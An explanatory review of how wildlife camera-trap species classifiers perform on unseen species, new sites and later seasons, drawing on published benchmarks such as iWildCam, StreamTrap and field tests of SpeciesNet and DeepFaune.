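# How wildlife camera-trap classifiers handle species, places and conditions missing from their training data

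## How camera-trap images are classified and how deployment differs from training

A camera trap is a camera that ecologists fix to a tree and leave unattended, with a sensor that triggers it when a warm body moves in front of it. The pictures show which species live in a place and what they do there. Image classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled photographs to identify the species in new ones, now do much of this identification. The new photographs rarely match the training photographs. They come from other forests and seasons, and sometimes they show a species that was not in the training data.

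The classifiers exist because camera traps take so many images. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes cameras in the American Southwest that take up to five frames per trigger, about a second apart. Some frames are empty because wind or heat rising from the ground tripped the sensor, or because the animal had already walked out of view. A survey with about 80 cameras, which *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls relatively modest, collects millions of images a year. The paper estimates that one trained expert needs around 200 full working days to label a million. According to *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026), a laptop running SpeciesNet, Google's free classifier, can process about 30,000 images a day, and a cheap gaming graphics card can process 250,000 or more.

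### From photograph to label

Camera-trap software usually works in two stages. First, a detector draws a box around each animal without identifying the species. The standard detector, MegaDetector, labels each box only as animal, person or vehicle. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) attributes its good record across very different regions to these broad labels, since it doesn't have to identify species. The software then crops the image to each animal box and passes the crop to a species classifier. Boxes containing people or vehicles skip the second stage and keep the detector's label, as in the British pipeline described in *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026).

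According to Google's *SpeciesNet* documentation, the software resizes the crop to 480 by 480 pixels, and the classifier returns the five labels with the highest confidence scores, along with those scores. A project can then set a threshold, such as 0.9, accept the labels that score above it and have a person review the other images.

Cropping is worth the extra stage. In *To crop or not to crop*, Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) compared crops with whole images on a very large dataset and found that cropping improved macro-average F1 by around 25%. F1 combines two kinds of accuracy, precision and recall, and the macro-average gives rare species the same weight as common ones. Some tools do everything in one pass, and the alerting software in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) supports both designs.

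A detector that is trained only to find animals can draw an accurate box around a species that the classifier has no label for. The classifier then receives the crop and can assign only labels from a fixed list of species and other categories. Longer lists leave fewer gaps, but none covers every species. SpeciesNet has 2,498 categories. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026), a classifier for African tropical forests, has 64, up from 35 in the previous version.

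### Why an unseen animal still gets a name

Suppose a classifier's label list holds just deer, fox and badger. For each crop the network computes one raw score per label, called a logit, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(badger) = exp(z_badger) / [exp(z_deer) + exp(z_fox) + exp(z_badger)]

and likewise for the other two. A clear picture of a deer might produce logits of 6 for deer, 1 for fox and 0 for badger. Softmax turns these into 0.99, 0.01 and 0.00, and the label is right.

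Now suppose the camera photographs a wild boar, a species missing from the training data. The logits are 1 for deer, 0 for fox and 4 for badger. Their exponentials are 2.7, 1 and 54.6, so badger gets a probability of 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. The boar is recorded as a badger, and with a review threshold of 0.9, no one checks the image.

The boar gets a wrong name because the three numbers have to add up to 1 and there is no fourth slot for "something else", so one of the three names must win. The confidence is high because softmax responds only to the differences between logits. Subtracting 4 from each of the boar's logits gives −3, −4 and 0, and badger still gets 0.94. The score would therefore be the same even if the network had found almost no sign of any listed animal, as long as badger led by the same margin. A score of 0.94 compares badger only with deer and fox, not with any other animal.

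The classifier may also favor the wrong label by a wide margin, because training rewards whatever features separate the listed species from each other. A low, heavy body on short legs may be enough to tell a badger from a deer or a fox, but an unlisted boar has that build too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about a model that separates cats from dogs, which may confidently mislabel an airplane that happens to share a feature that tells the two apart.

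A model of this kind is a closed-set classifier. It assumes that the images it classifies come from the same distribution as its training images, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption. Field tools relax this assumption with rules such as falling back to "mammal" when no species scores well, but a rule triggered by low scores doesn't catch a boar misclassified with a score of 0.94.

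### What changes between training and use

The boar is an example of a species missing from the label list, and real cases are easy to find. Birch and Morris report that the Wildlife Observatory of Australia had to train its own version of SpeciesNet because the original's 2,498 categories did not include animals such as the musky rat-kangaroo and the orange-footed scrubfowl.

Such gaps matter especially to ecologists. Miao and colleagues point out that a species appearing for the first time may be recolonising old territory, may have been reintroduced, or may be a harmful invader. It may also have been there all along but been too rare for any camera to have caught it. Rare animals also leave few pictures to train on. In the images from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique, baboons, warthogs and waterbuck make up more than 60% of the animal pictures, while pangolins, a protected species,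 appear in only 22 pictures.

Errors of this type also tend to go unnoticed. *Scout* (Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which a small model on the camera sends pictures of unfamiliar animals to a much larger model in the cloud, then learns the names it returns. When the small model mistakes a new species for a familiar one, the picture stays on the camera and the system loses that chance to learn the species.

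At a new site, the animals may all be on the label list while the background, camera angle and light are new. To isolate the effect of these changes, Beery and colleagues built their dataset from 20 camera locations within one region, so that the species stayed much the same from camera to camera, and explicitly left never-before-seen species for later work. Accuracy can fall sharply at new sites even when the label list is complete. Rastikerdar and colleagues report that SpeciesNet's accuracy was 93.7% at Serengeti sites from its training data and 69.2% at unfamiliar sites in Nkhotakota, though the two places differ in more than background, camera angle and light.

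Conditions also change at a camera that never moves. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 fixed cameras, each for at least six months, as vegetation, weather and the animals present changed. They measured how much the species mix changed from one interval, usually a month, to the next by adding up the absolute changes in each species' share of the images. If deer fall from 80% to 50% of the images and foxes rise from 20% to 50%, the score is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Scores range from 0, for no change, to 2, when the two intervals have no species in common. Averaged over all intervals, one example camera scored 0.12 and another 0.77. At a typical camera, the two most common species account for about 71% of the images, so if one of them migrates, most of the images the classifier receives can change within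 weeks.

In the Caltech Camera Traps collection, daytime pictures are in colour and most night pictures are grey infrared images (*Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, 2026). Night pictures are not always harder, and an image can look quite unlike the training data and still be easy. The wolf detector in *ShadowWolf* (2025) generally scored better on 334 night images than on 806 daytime ones. The paper suggests this is because the infrared lamp reaches only about 15 metres, so the distant wolves that the detector tends to miss by day do not show up at night at all.

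### When to name and when to flag

Suppose a classifier has been trained on pictures of deer and other animals, all taken in daylight. It should still label an infrared picture of a deer as "deer", although the picture has no colour, is lit by the camera itself, and looks unlike the training pictures by almost any measure. If boar were missing from the training data, the classifier should flag a picture of one for a person to check, even if the picture is sharp, was taken at noon, and comes from a camera that supplied training data.

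A system that flags unusual-looking images gets both cases wrong, sending the deer to a reviewer and accepting the boar. For this reason, Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues reject the idea that one can always screen out unusual images first and classify the rest. Their paper, *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025), also uses the infrared example.

Open-set recognition covers both the boar and the deer. The system must correctly name the animals on its list and reject any that are not on it. The criterion is whether the category is new, which *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) distinguishes from whether the model is uncertain and whether the image has changed at the pixel level. The broader term "out-of-distribution" covers any input unlike the training data, whether in category, appearance or both. The infrared deer is out of distribution, but the system should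 still name it.

Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues treat out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition as generally the same problem for classifiers, because out-of-distribution detection by convention looks for new classes. *COOkeD* (2025) follows that convention and counts a known class in strange lighting as in-distribution. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, prefer to separate new categories (semantic shift) from changed appearance (covariate shift). They give the example of a driving system that has learned to recognise cars by day. It should raise one kind of alarm for a bicycle, which is a new category, and a different kind at nightfall, when it may recognise cars less well because their appearance has changed.

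The two-axis view suits camera traps better. An alarm for changed appearance can warn a project that accuracy may have dropped at a site, but it cannot show that a new species has arrived. Detecting new categories can also conflict with staying accurate when appearance changes. When Li and colleagues trained a small image model to make low-confidence predictions on a set of outside images, it became better at detecting most kinds of new category, but its accuracy on familiar categories in altered pictures fell by over 10%.

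### How studies score the results

Recall and precision measure how well a classifier identifies a listed species. Recall is the share of that species' images that get the right label. Precision is the share of images with that label that show the species. Suppose a camera takes 500 pictures of foxes and 500 of other animals. If the classifier labels 450 of the fox pictures correctly and mistakes 10 of the others for foxes, its recall for foxes is 450 / 500, or 90%, and its precision is 450 / 460, or about 98%.

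Now suppose most of the foxes leave, so that the next 1,000 pictures contain 50 foxes and 950 other animals. If the classifier makes each type of mistake at the same rate as before, it finds 45 of the foxes and mislabels 19 other animals as foxes. Recall is still 90%, but precision has dropped to 45 / 64, or 70%, only because the mix of species changed.

How well a classifier rejects unseen animals depends on where the threshold is set, so rejection needs other measures. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random picture of a known animal gets a higher familiarity score than a random picture of an unknown one. Suppose four known animals score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two unknown animals, both boar, score 0.94 and 0.40. The known animal scores higher in six of the eight pairs of one known animal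 and one boar, so AUROC is 6 / 8 = 0.75. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Li and colleagues trained a model on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by how far their features (the numbers the network uses to represent an image) were from those of the training pictures. The features of dogs and cats overlapped, and AUROC was 0.537.

FPR95 instead fixes the threshold at the point where the system accepts 95% of the known animals, then measures the share of unknown animals it also accepts. A lower FPR95 is better. If the system accepts 3 out of 10 boar, FPR95 is 30%, and the novel detection rate, the share of unseen animals that the system flags, is 70%. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 above 60% for methods that rely on the classifier's own outputs, so the confident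 mistake with the boar is not unusual.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how rare the unseen animals are, and in the field they may be very rare. Suppose a season brings 10,000 pictures of known species and 20 of boar, which were missing from the training data, and FPR95 is 30%. The threshold that accepts 95% of the known-species pictures flags the other 5%, or 500 pictures, along with 14 of the boar pictures. A reviewer has to go through 514 pictures to find those 14, and the other 6 boar pictures are recorded as other species.

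## Experiments with held-out sites and later months

Researchers isolate the effect of a change in place or season by keeping the species the same. They train a classifier on images from some cameras and test it on images from others, or train it on a camera's earlier images and test it on later ones. Nearly every animal in these tests has a label that the classifier learned in training, so almost every mistake is a known animal given the wrong label.

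### New cameras, same species

The design goes back to the 2018 experiment by Beery and colleagues, who used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. Their 15 labels include single species, such as coyote, and groups, such as bird. They picked nine locations at random for testing and one for tuning. At the other ten, they trained on images from even-numbered days and tested on images from odd-numbered days. They alternated days because splitting the images at a single date would have added a change of season to the comparison.

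The classifier misclassified 19.06% of images from the locations where it had trained and 41.04% from new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of locations, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Adding more data of the same kind would be an inefficient remedy, because even in the best case it took about 20 times as many training images to bring the error rate at new locations down to the rate at familiar ones.

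Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, found a larger drop in accuracy. They used 47,279 images from 36 locations in Alberta, Canada, with 55 labels for animals and human activities. The best of their six networks labelled 95.6% of images correctly at familiar locations. The same network averaged 68.7% at new locations, over five rounds that each held out a different fifth of the sites.

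The true effect of place is probably smaller than those 27 points. The cameras take bursts of five pictures, one second apart. For the familiar-location test, the researchers randomly assigned 90% of individual pictures to training and 10% to testing, so nearly every test picture had a near-duplicate from the same burst in the training set. Some species, such as the Canada goose, also appeared only at particular locations. When all of those locations fell in the test group, the classifier had no training images of the species and could not identify it. These errors count toward the total for new places, although the missing species caused them.

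A larger test, iWildCam, covers 182 species and is part of *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets whose training and test data differ in realistic ways. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports 129,809 training images from 243 cameras, 8,154 test images from the same cameras, and 42,791 test images from 48 other cameras. A standard network's macro F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 47.0 on the cameras used in training and 31.0 on the new ones.

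The gap between familiar and new cameras seems to arise in training, rather than because the new cameras are harder. One could check this by training a second model partly on images from the new cameras and comparing the two models on the same test pictures. *WILDS* does this for several of its datasets but not for iWildCam, on the grounds that a random split of so many cameras should leave both groups about equally hard. A result in *AutoFT* (2024) fits that assumption. Before any training on iWildCam, CLIP, a general-purpose model pretrained on images paired with text, scores 8.7 on the familiar cameras and 11.0 on the new ones. Both scores are very poor, but CLIP does no worse on the new cameras.

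*WILDS* also tested three training methods meant to make a model less dependent on its training cameras. CORAL pushes the network's features towards the same average and spread at every camera, and scored 32.8 on new cameras, compared with 31.0 for ordinary training. IRM penalises features that would need a different classifier at each camera, and scored 15.1. Group DRO concentrates on the camera with the highest loss, and scored 23.9.

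Bigger pretrained models have improved results more. The table shows macro F1 on iWildCam for the 2020 network and later versions of CLIP, including one trained with the method in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), which limits how much training can change CLIP's original features.

| Model and training | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Gap |
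|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, 2020 (*WILDS*) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Smaller CLIP, 2024 (*AutoFT*) | 51.0 | 38.3 | 12.7 |
| Smaller CLIP, 2026 (*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*) | 49.6 | 38.1 | 11.5 |
| Larger CLIP, 2024 (*AutoFT*) | 63.5 | 52.0 | 11.5 |

The larger model scored 52.0 on new cameras, higher than every earlier entry on the benchmark's leaderboard and higher than the 2020 network's score on the cameras it was trained on. The gap between scores on training cameras and new cameras has narrowed much less than the scores have risen. With the smaller model, the score on new cameras barely changed between 2024 and 2026.

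Part of *AutoFT*'s gain comes from how it chooses its training settings. It runs hundreds of short training trials with different mixtures of nine loss terms (the quantities that training aims to reduce) and keeps the mixture that does best on 1,000 labelled images from cameras that supply no training or test images. When the smaller model's settings were chosen using familiar cameras instead, its score rose to 52.3 on familiar cameras and fell to 35.8 on new ones. A project that chooses a classifier's training settings using only its existing cameras can therefore make the classifier worse at new sites.

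All these held-out cameras come from the same collections as the training cameras. Other people's images differ from the training data in more ways, so the drop in performance could well be larger for finished tools tested on them.

### Backgrounds and local species frequencies

A fixed camera photographs the same trees and rocks thousands of times. If nine in ten animals at that camera are deer, a network can get 90% of that camera's training pictures right by recognising the background and predicting "deer". Ordinary training doesn't discourage this, because the background does predict the label.

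Relying on the background causes the most errors when the animal is hard to make out. Suppose a fox is three times as likely as a deer to produce a particular blurred shape. At a training camera that records nine deer for every fox, the odds of fox to deer are 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, so "deer" is the better answer. At a new site where the two species are equally common, the odds are 3 to 1 for fox, but the classifier may still answer "deer" if the undergrowth resembles that at the training camera.

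Cropping tests this explanation because it removes most of the background. In *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, Vyskočil and Picek (2024) trained three networks on three versions of Beery and colleagues' images: whole pictures, crops around the animal made with MegaDetector, and crops with the remaining background erased by Segment Anything. They report that removing the background halves the error at new locations. For BEiTV2, accuracy at the new location was 53.0% on whole pictures, 75.0% on crops and 75.5% on crops with the background erased, so the error fell from 47% to about 25%. Nearly all of this improvement came from cropping.

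Erasing the last background pixels lowered the other two networks' accuracy at the new location by 2.7 and 4.4 points. Segment Anything made poor cut-outs of small animals and in infrared images, and a bad cut-out can remove part of the animal, so these drops don't prove that the background pixels were harmless.

Cropping also enlarges the animal, which makes it harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from removing the background. A network that shrinks a whole photograph to a few hundred pixels across may keep very little detail of a distant coyote, whereas a crop preserves it. If cropping worked only by hiding the background, it should help little at familiar locations, where the background is a useful clue. Yet in Beery and colleagues' experiment, cropping cut the error by more than half at both familiar locations (from 19.06% to 8.14%) and new ones (from 41.04% to 19.56%), and the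 proportional reduction was slightly larger at the familiar locations. That pattern points to detail as much as to background. BEiTV2's results favour the background explanation, since cropping cut its error by about 30% at familiar locations and 47% at the new one.

The 2018 numbers deserve more weight here because that test used nine new locations. Vyskočil and Picek compared their networks on the validation images, and in Beery and colleagues' split, the new-location validation images all come from a single camera. The same limit applies to another of Vyskočil and Picek's results. On whole pictures, the network ResNeXt-50 had the best accuracy of nine networks at familiar locations (86.8%) and the worst at the new one (35.8%), while EfficientViT-L3 scored 83.5% and 60.4%. This shows that a network can be accurate at familiar sites and very inaccurate elsewhere, but results from one camera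 can't show how often that happens.

Neither experiment eliminated the gap in accuracy. With cropped images, the three networks were still 10 to 15 points less accurate at the new location than at familiar ones. Cropping does not remove differences in lighting, camera angle or the animal's distance from the camera.

### The same camera in later months

Many projects leave their cameras in place for years and need a classifier that will keep working there. Jeon and colleagues built a benchmark called StreamTrap to test this, using the 546 fixed cameras, drawn from 17 datasets, whose changing species mix they measured. They divided each camera's images into 30-day intervals, merging any with fewer than 200 images into a neighbour. A model may train on labelled images from every interval so far and is then tested on the next one. All images are crops around animals that MegaDetector found with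 a confidence above 0.8, so the benchmark excludes animals that the detector missed.

The starting model, BioCLIP 2, was pretrained on biological images and text and can classify more than 800,000 species. It turns a crop into a list of numbers, does the same for the common name of each candidate species, and picks the name whose numbers match the crop's best. It can therefore work at a camera without training images from that site, which is called zero-shot classification. Jeon and colleagues gave it a list of the species expected at each camera.

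Without training on images from the site, BioCLIP 2 had an average accuracy of 84.3%, compared with 72.3% for the general-purpose CLIP. It was more than 90% accurate at 161 of the 546 cameras, where a project could use it without further training, but only 50% to 80% accurate at another 162.

Jeon and colleagues found that retraining a model on labelled images from a site lowered its accuracy at all 20 cameras they tested, which they had chosen to cover the range from easy to hard. After each interval, they retrained BioCLIP 2 in the ordinary way on everything collected so far and tested it on the following interval. Its average accuracy was 53.2%, compared with 75.8% for the model they had not retrained. The drop was less than a percentage point at some cameras and 54.6 points at the worst, where accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%.

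The drop looks worse in StreamTrap's scores than it would in a count of correct pictures, because StreamTrap averages accuracy over species, giving each species equal weight. If 90% of a camera's pictures show deer and four other species share the rest, a model that labels every picture "deer" gets 90% of the pictures right but scores 20%. A retrained model may still label most pictures correctly and fail mainly on the less common species, but those failures matter most to an ecologist who wants to know which species are present.

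### Why retraining can hurt

Change over time only partly explains why training a model at a site can give worse results than no training. Jeon and colleagues also trained a model at each site on images from all the intervals, including later ones, and tested it on other images from the same intervals. This isn't possible in practice, but it removes most of the difference between past and future. Ordinary training still gave a worse result than no training at 214 of the 546 cameras.

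The training images are badly unbalanced. At an average camera, the two most common species have about 4,500 images together and the two rarest have about 49. Suppose the training set has 90 deer and 10 foxes, and a picture is so dark that it fits both equally well. Ordinary training fits the 90-to-10 split by raising the deer logit above the fox logit by ln 9, or about 2.2. That advantage applies to every later picture, including those taken after foxes have become common. A species with no images in the past intervals is at an even greater disadvantage, because training only pushes its logit down.

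Jeon and colleagues' improved recipe changes the loss function to counter this. For a picture whose true species is y, with logits z and n_c training images of species c, the loss is

−log [ n_y exp(z_y) / Σ_c n_c exp(z_c) ]

The image counts now account for how common each species is. Equal logits already give the dark picture probabilities of 90% for deer and 10% for the other species, so training does not push the deer logit higher. The model labels new pictures using the logits without the counts, which removes the advantage for deer.

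The other part of the recipe, a technique called LoRA, limits how much of the model can change. Ordinary retraining adjusts every weight and can overwrite what BioCLIP 2 learned from its much larger training set. LoRA freezes those weights and trains a small set of added ones. In a trial at 20 cameras with images from all intervals, ordinary retraining reached 85.9%, the new loss alone 85.1%, LoRA alone 86.0%, and the two together 90.3%.

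When trained on past data and tested on the next interval, a realistic setup, the recipe averaged 82.2% accuracy across the 20 tabulated cameras, 6.4 points higher than BioCLIP 2 without retraining. It raised accuracy by more than 26 points at two of the cameras where BioCLIP 2 had been weakest. But retraining can reduce accuracy where the model already works well. The recipe lowered accuracy at five cameras, four of which were among the six where BioCLIP 2 had been strongest.

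Training with the same recipe on all the intervals reached 90.4%, and Jeon and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to changes between one interval and the next. They tried three corrections at another 50 cameras, where the recipe alone scored 79.8%. Raising the logits of species that were missing or rare in the recent images brought the score to 83.7%, and averaging the retrained weights with the original ones gave 83.2%. Choosing the best model from any earlier interval did better, at 86.1%, perhaps because next month can resemble the same season last year more than this month. All three scores are upper limits, because the researchers picked the best setting, or the best old model, by checking it against labels from later images.

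### Predicting which sites will fail

Project teams want to know whether a model will work at a new site before they label any images. Jeon and colleagues tested the simplest signal available, the model's own confidence. For each camera, they averaged BioCLIP 2's highest softmax probability over the images and compared this average with the model's true accuracy at that camera. The two were moderately correlated, but many cameras were far from the trend. Some exceptions are expected because softmax can give a wrong label a high score.

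*Improving Baselines in the Wild* found that a model's validation score on iWildCam was only weakly related to its test score, which makes it hard to choose a good model in advance. Conformal prediction, a method for giving a model's answers a guaranteed error rate, can miss that rate when the calibration and test images come from different cameras. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tries to correct this. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats predicting a model's accuracy on unlabelled, unfamiliar data as a research problem of its own.

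Camera-trap projects must repeatedly decide whether to label the latest images and retrain, and stopping early is risky. At eight cameras with more than a year of images, a model whose training stopped after the first quarter of the intervals averaged 73.1% on the later ones, while BioCLIP 2 with no site training averaged 76.2%. Stopping after three quarters gave 82.7%. These averages cover different periods, so small differences between them mean little, but a few months of training clearly wasn't enough.

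Retraining every time can also lower accuracy. Jeon and colleagues collected decisions from 80 cameras, half of them cases where retraining improved accuracy on the next interval and half where it didn't. In the first group, accuracy was 89.6% with retraining and 64.6% without it. In the second, it was 65.3% with retraining and 86.2% without it.

Two rules for deciding whether to retrain used only unlabelled images. One triggered retraining when the model's average confidence fell below a threshold, and the other when the new images' features lay far from those of the labelled images. Each made the right choice 47–48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Both rules measure how unfamiliar the new images are, but whether retraining will help also depends on which species appear next month, and that may not be predictable from this month's images.

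### The species these tests leave out

StreamTrap's main results assume that someone has already listed the species at each camera and that every animal in the test is on the list. They also exclude any species with fewer than ten images in an interval. Jeon and colleagues relaxed each assumption at ten randomly chosen cameras. The table gives the average accuracy per species, in percent.

| Model | Species listed for the site | All 1,096 labels | Site list, with rare species in the test |
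|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2, no site training | 82.5 | 37.8 | 73.1 |
| Improved recipe, past intervals | 83.7 | 76.7 | 73.4 |
| Improved recipe, all intervals | 88.3 | 86.1 | 66.8 |

The model trained on all intervals was the best of the three on the site's usual animals but the worst once the test included rare ones. Jeon and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to the common species and lost some of BioCLIP 2's ability to recognise other species. Testing a retrained model only on common animals would not reveal this problem.

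In the test the researchers call "open-set", the model had to choose from all 1,096 labels used anywhere in StreamTrap at each camera. The animals in the pictures stayed the same, but accuracy without site training fell from 82.5% to 37.8% because the model had many more wrong names to choose from, including those of similar-looking animals from other continents. The test doesn't measure open-set recognition, because every animal pictured had a correct label on the list and the model had no way to answer "none of these".

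Those two numbers also show why projects prefer short species lists, but short lists have a drawback that StreamTrap cannot measure. Even if BioCLIP 2 can recognise a wild boar, it cannot label one as a boar at a site whose list omits the species.

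## Tests of released tools on other people's images

Ecologists can download a trained classifier and run it on images from a project that contributed nothing to its training. The sites, camera models and way people mount the cameras are all new to the classifier, and some of the animals may be missing from its label list. Tests on outside images measure the combined effect of these changes, but few can separate their individual effects.

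### MLWIC2 and other early platforms

MLWIC2, a free package for the programming language R, is an early example. In *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020) trained its species model on about 2.7 million images from 18 studies in 10 US states. The model has labels for 58 species or groups, plus one for empty images. It was 96.8% accurate on a random tenth of the images held out from training. The researchers then ran it on four North American collections that had supplied no training images.

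| Outside collection | Images | Accuracy | Right label among top five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan | 5,200 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Caltech Camera Traps | 218,147 | 56.2% | 74.4% |
| ENA24 | 5,285 | 50.7% | 64.9% |
| Missouri | 5,008 | 36.3% | 65.2% |

The 96.8% accuracy is too optimistic because it comes from a random split, like Schneider and colleagues' figure for familiar locations. But the random split doesn't explain why accuracy on other people's images ranges from 36% to 91%.

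Missing species could explain some of the spread, and the top-five column limits how much. The model cannot guess a species it has no label for, so such species could appear in at most the 35% of Missouri pictures where all five guesses were wrong. In another 29%, the model ranked the correct label second to fifth. At least 45% of the Missouri errors were therefore on pictures whose correct label was available to the model.

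Differences between the images probably matter too. MLWIC2 classifies the whole image rather than a crop, and the Missouri collection comes from research on finding animals in highly cluttered scenes. The Saskatchewan images came from the MLWIC2 team's own study, so they may have resembled the training images more closely. Variety in the training data also helped. When Tabak and colleagues trained versions of the model on between one and all 18 of their datasets, accuracy on outside images rose with the number of datasets.

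*An evaluation of platforms for processing camera-trap data using artificial intelligence* (Vélez, McShea and colleagues, 2022) tested MLWIC2 and two online platforms, Conservation AI and Wildlife Insights, on images from Montana, the Orinoquía region of Colombia, the Kgalagadi in southern Africa, and Asia. In nearly all collections, recall for individual species was below 0.70, while precision was sometimes above 0.90. Where precision was high, an ecologist could trust most of a tool's labels but would still have to search the remaining images for animals it had missed. Vélez and colleagues concluded that most users would still need to review the output.

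Some species were much easier to identify than others. Wildlife Insights reached an F1 score of 0.99 for ostriches in the Kgalagadi, where few other animals look like them. But its published precision and recall curves cover only eight species across the four collections, because few species names appeared in both the human labels and the tool's output. MLWIC2 has a North American label list, so it had no correct name for many of the animals in the Colombian, African and Asian pictures. Its results there combine the effects of a new place and an unsuitable label list.

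### Newer regional classifiers

A regional classifier has a shorter label list than a global one and is trained on images from the region where people will use it. In November 2026, Paul Fergus compared the two approaches in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, using 31,131 images from savanna in Kenya, desert in Namibia and woodland in Malawi. His regional tool, DeepFaune-SSA, has labels for 33 kinds of sub-Saharan animal. Both it and SpeciesNet, the global classifier, classify crops from MegaDetector. He also tested YOLOv10x and YOLO26x, which were trained on the same regional data as DeepFaune-SSA but find and name animals in a single pass.

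DeepFaune-SSA named the species correctly in 90.1% of images, YOLOv10x in 55.6%, YOLO26x in 54.7% and SpeciesNet in 53.0%. Two versions of DeepFaune-UK, a similar regional model for Britain, had scored 88.8% and 90.6% on different outside images.

These percentages are less certain than they would be if every image were independent. If one camera photographs the same zebra herd a hundred times, a model may get all the pictures right or all of them wrong. Fergus therefore drew 1,000 random samples of whole camera sites instead of single images, and recalculated accuracy for each sample. The resulting 95% confidence intervals were 89.4–90.8% for DeepFaune-SSA and 50.3–55.7% for SpeciesNet, so chance in the choice of sites can't explain the gap. The Namibian images have no site names, so he sampled short sequences of those images instead, which probably makes the intervals somewhat too narrow.

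The tools failed in different ways. The YOLO models found no animal in about a quarter of the images and named the animal correctly in 72% of the rest. SpeciesNet found an animal in 97.7% of images but gave a species name in only 57%. Most of its other answers were correct but coarser, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo, and Fergus counted them as errors because they wouldn't trigger a ranger's alert for buffalo. SpeciesNet gave a wrong species name in about 4% of images and a wrong coarser label in 7.8%, while DeepFaune-SSA gave a wrong species name in about 8%. A project that mainly wants to avoid false species records might rank the two tools differently from Fergus.

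Rastikerdar and colleagues had earlier reported an accuracy of 69.2% for SpeciesNet in Nkhotakota, the Malawian site, while Fergus reported 34.2%. Scoring rules and sampling probably also explain much of this difference. Fergus capped each species at 1,000 images per dataset, which reduces the weight of the most common animals.

Fergus sampled only images whose label matched one of DeepFaune-SSA's classes, so the test measures how DeepFaune-SSA performs in new places but not how it handles animals outside those classes. This sampling also favours DeepFaune-SSA, which chose from 33 labels known to cover the test, while SpeciesNet had many more wrong labels available, even with its list filtered by country. Fergus's group built every tool in the comparison except SpeciesNet. However, he didn't check whether SpeciesNet had trained on any of the test images, and any overlap would have helped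 it.

Cape porcupines and vervet monkeys were the closest the test came to unseen species. DeepFaune-SSA has labels for their relatives, the crested porcupine and the tantalus monkey. Fergus accepted those labels as correct at the genus level and left these pictures out of the 90.1% figure.

A classifier can report species that are absent from a dataset even when its label list includes every species present. DeepFaune-SSA labelled 76 aardvark images as giant pangolin and 68 eland images as bongo, although none of the three datasets contains either species. Unless someone checked the pictures, a project could mistake such labels for records of rare animals.

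DeepFaune-SSA's results also show how much a test on held-out sites can overstate a tool's performance elsewhere. The classifier had a macro F1 score of 0.991 on held-out sites from the projects that supplied its training data, while the full system scored 0.902 on the outside images. Animals that the detector missed contributed to the drop, but they account for only 1.6% of the images, so most of it must come from the classifier mislabelling animals.

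That is a reason for caution about the 97% accuracy reported in *DeepFaune New England* by Clarfeld, Gieder and colleagues (2025) for their classifier of 24 categories from northeastern North America. They tested it at camera locations that had supplied no training images but belonged to the same projects as the training locations. They also removed pictures of animals outside the 24 categories, pictures with more than one species, and animals that MegaDetector had detected with a confidence below 0.75. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* similarly warns that its British detector was tested on images from the same pool as its training images, so its scores don't establish how it will do at a new site, with a new camera model or in a new season.

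### Animals missing from the label list

Few tests of released tools deliberately include animals that the tool has no label for. Clarfeld and colleagues ran a small one while preparing to train from the original DeepFaune, which recognises 30 kinds of European animal. To find the best European label to start from for each American one, they gave DeepFaune 20 pictures from each of their 24 categories. In each of 21 categories, DeepFaune gave more than half the pictures the same European label.

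Some of those labels were reasonable. American martens and fishers were mostly labeled "mustelid", which is their family. But white-tailed deer were labeled as roe deer, and skunks as European badgers. Opossums had no majority label.

This consistency makes the mistakes harder to notice. An ecologist might suspect a problem if a classifier spread skunks across ten labels, but if it labels most of them as badgers, the results look like a badger population. Taking the most common label from a burst of pictures wouldn't help, because that label would often be badger. The experiment used few pictures and didn't report confidence scores, so we can't tell from it how many of these wrong labels a review threshold would have caught.

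DeepFaune New England has no labels for mink, river otter, muskrat or beaver, because few of its training cameras stood in wet habitats. It also lacks labels for cottontail rabbits and Canada lynx. Clarfeld and colleagues expect it to misclassify these animals, for example by labeling a mink as a fisher, and they encourage manual checks. Its categories cover nearly 99% of the available images from the region, so the missing species barely affect overall accuracy, but they could affect a large share of the pictures from a camera beside a beaver pond.

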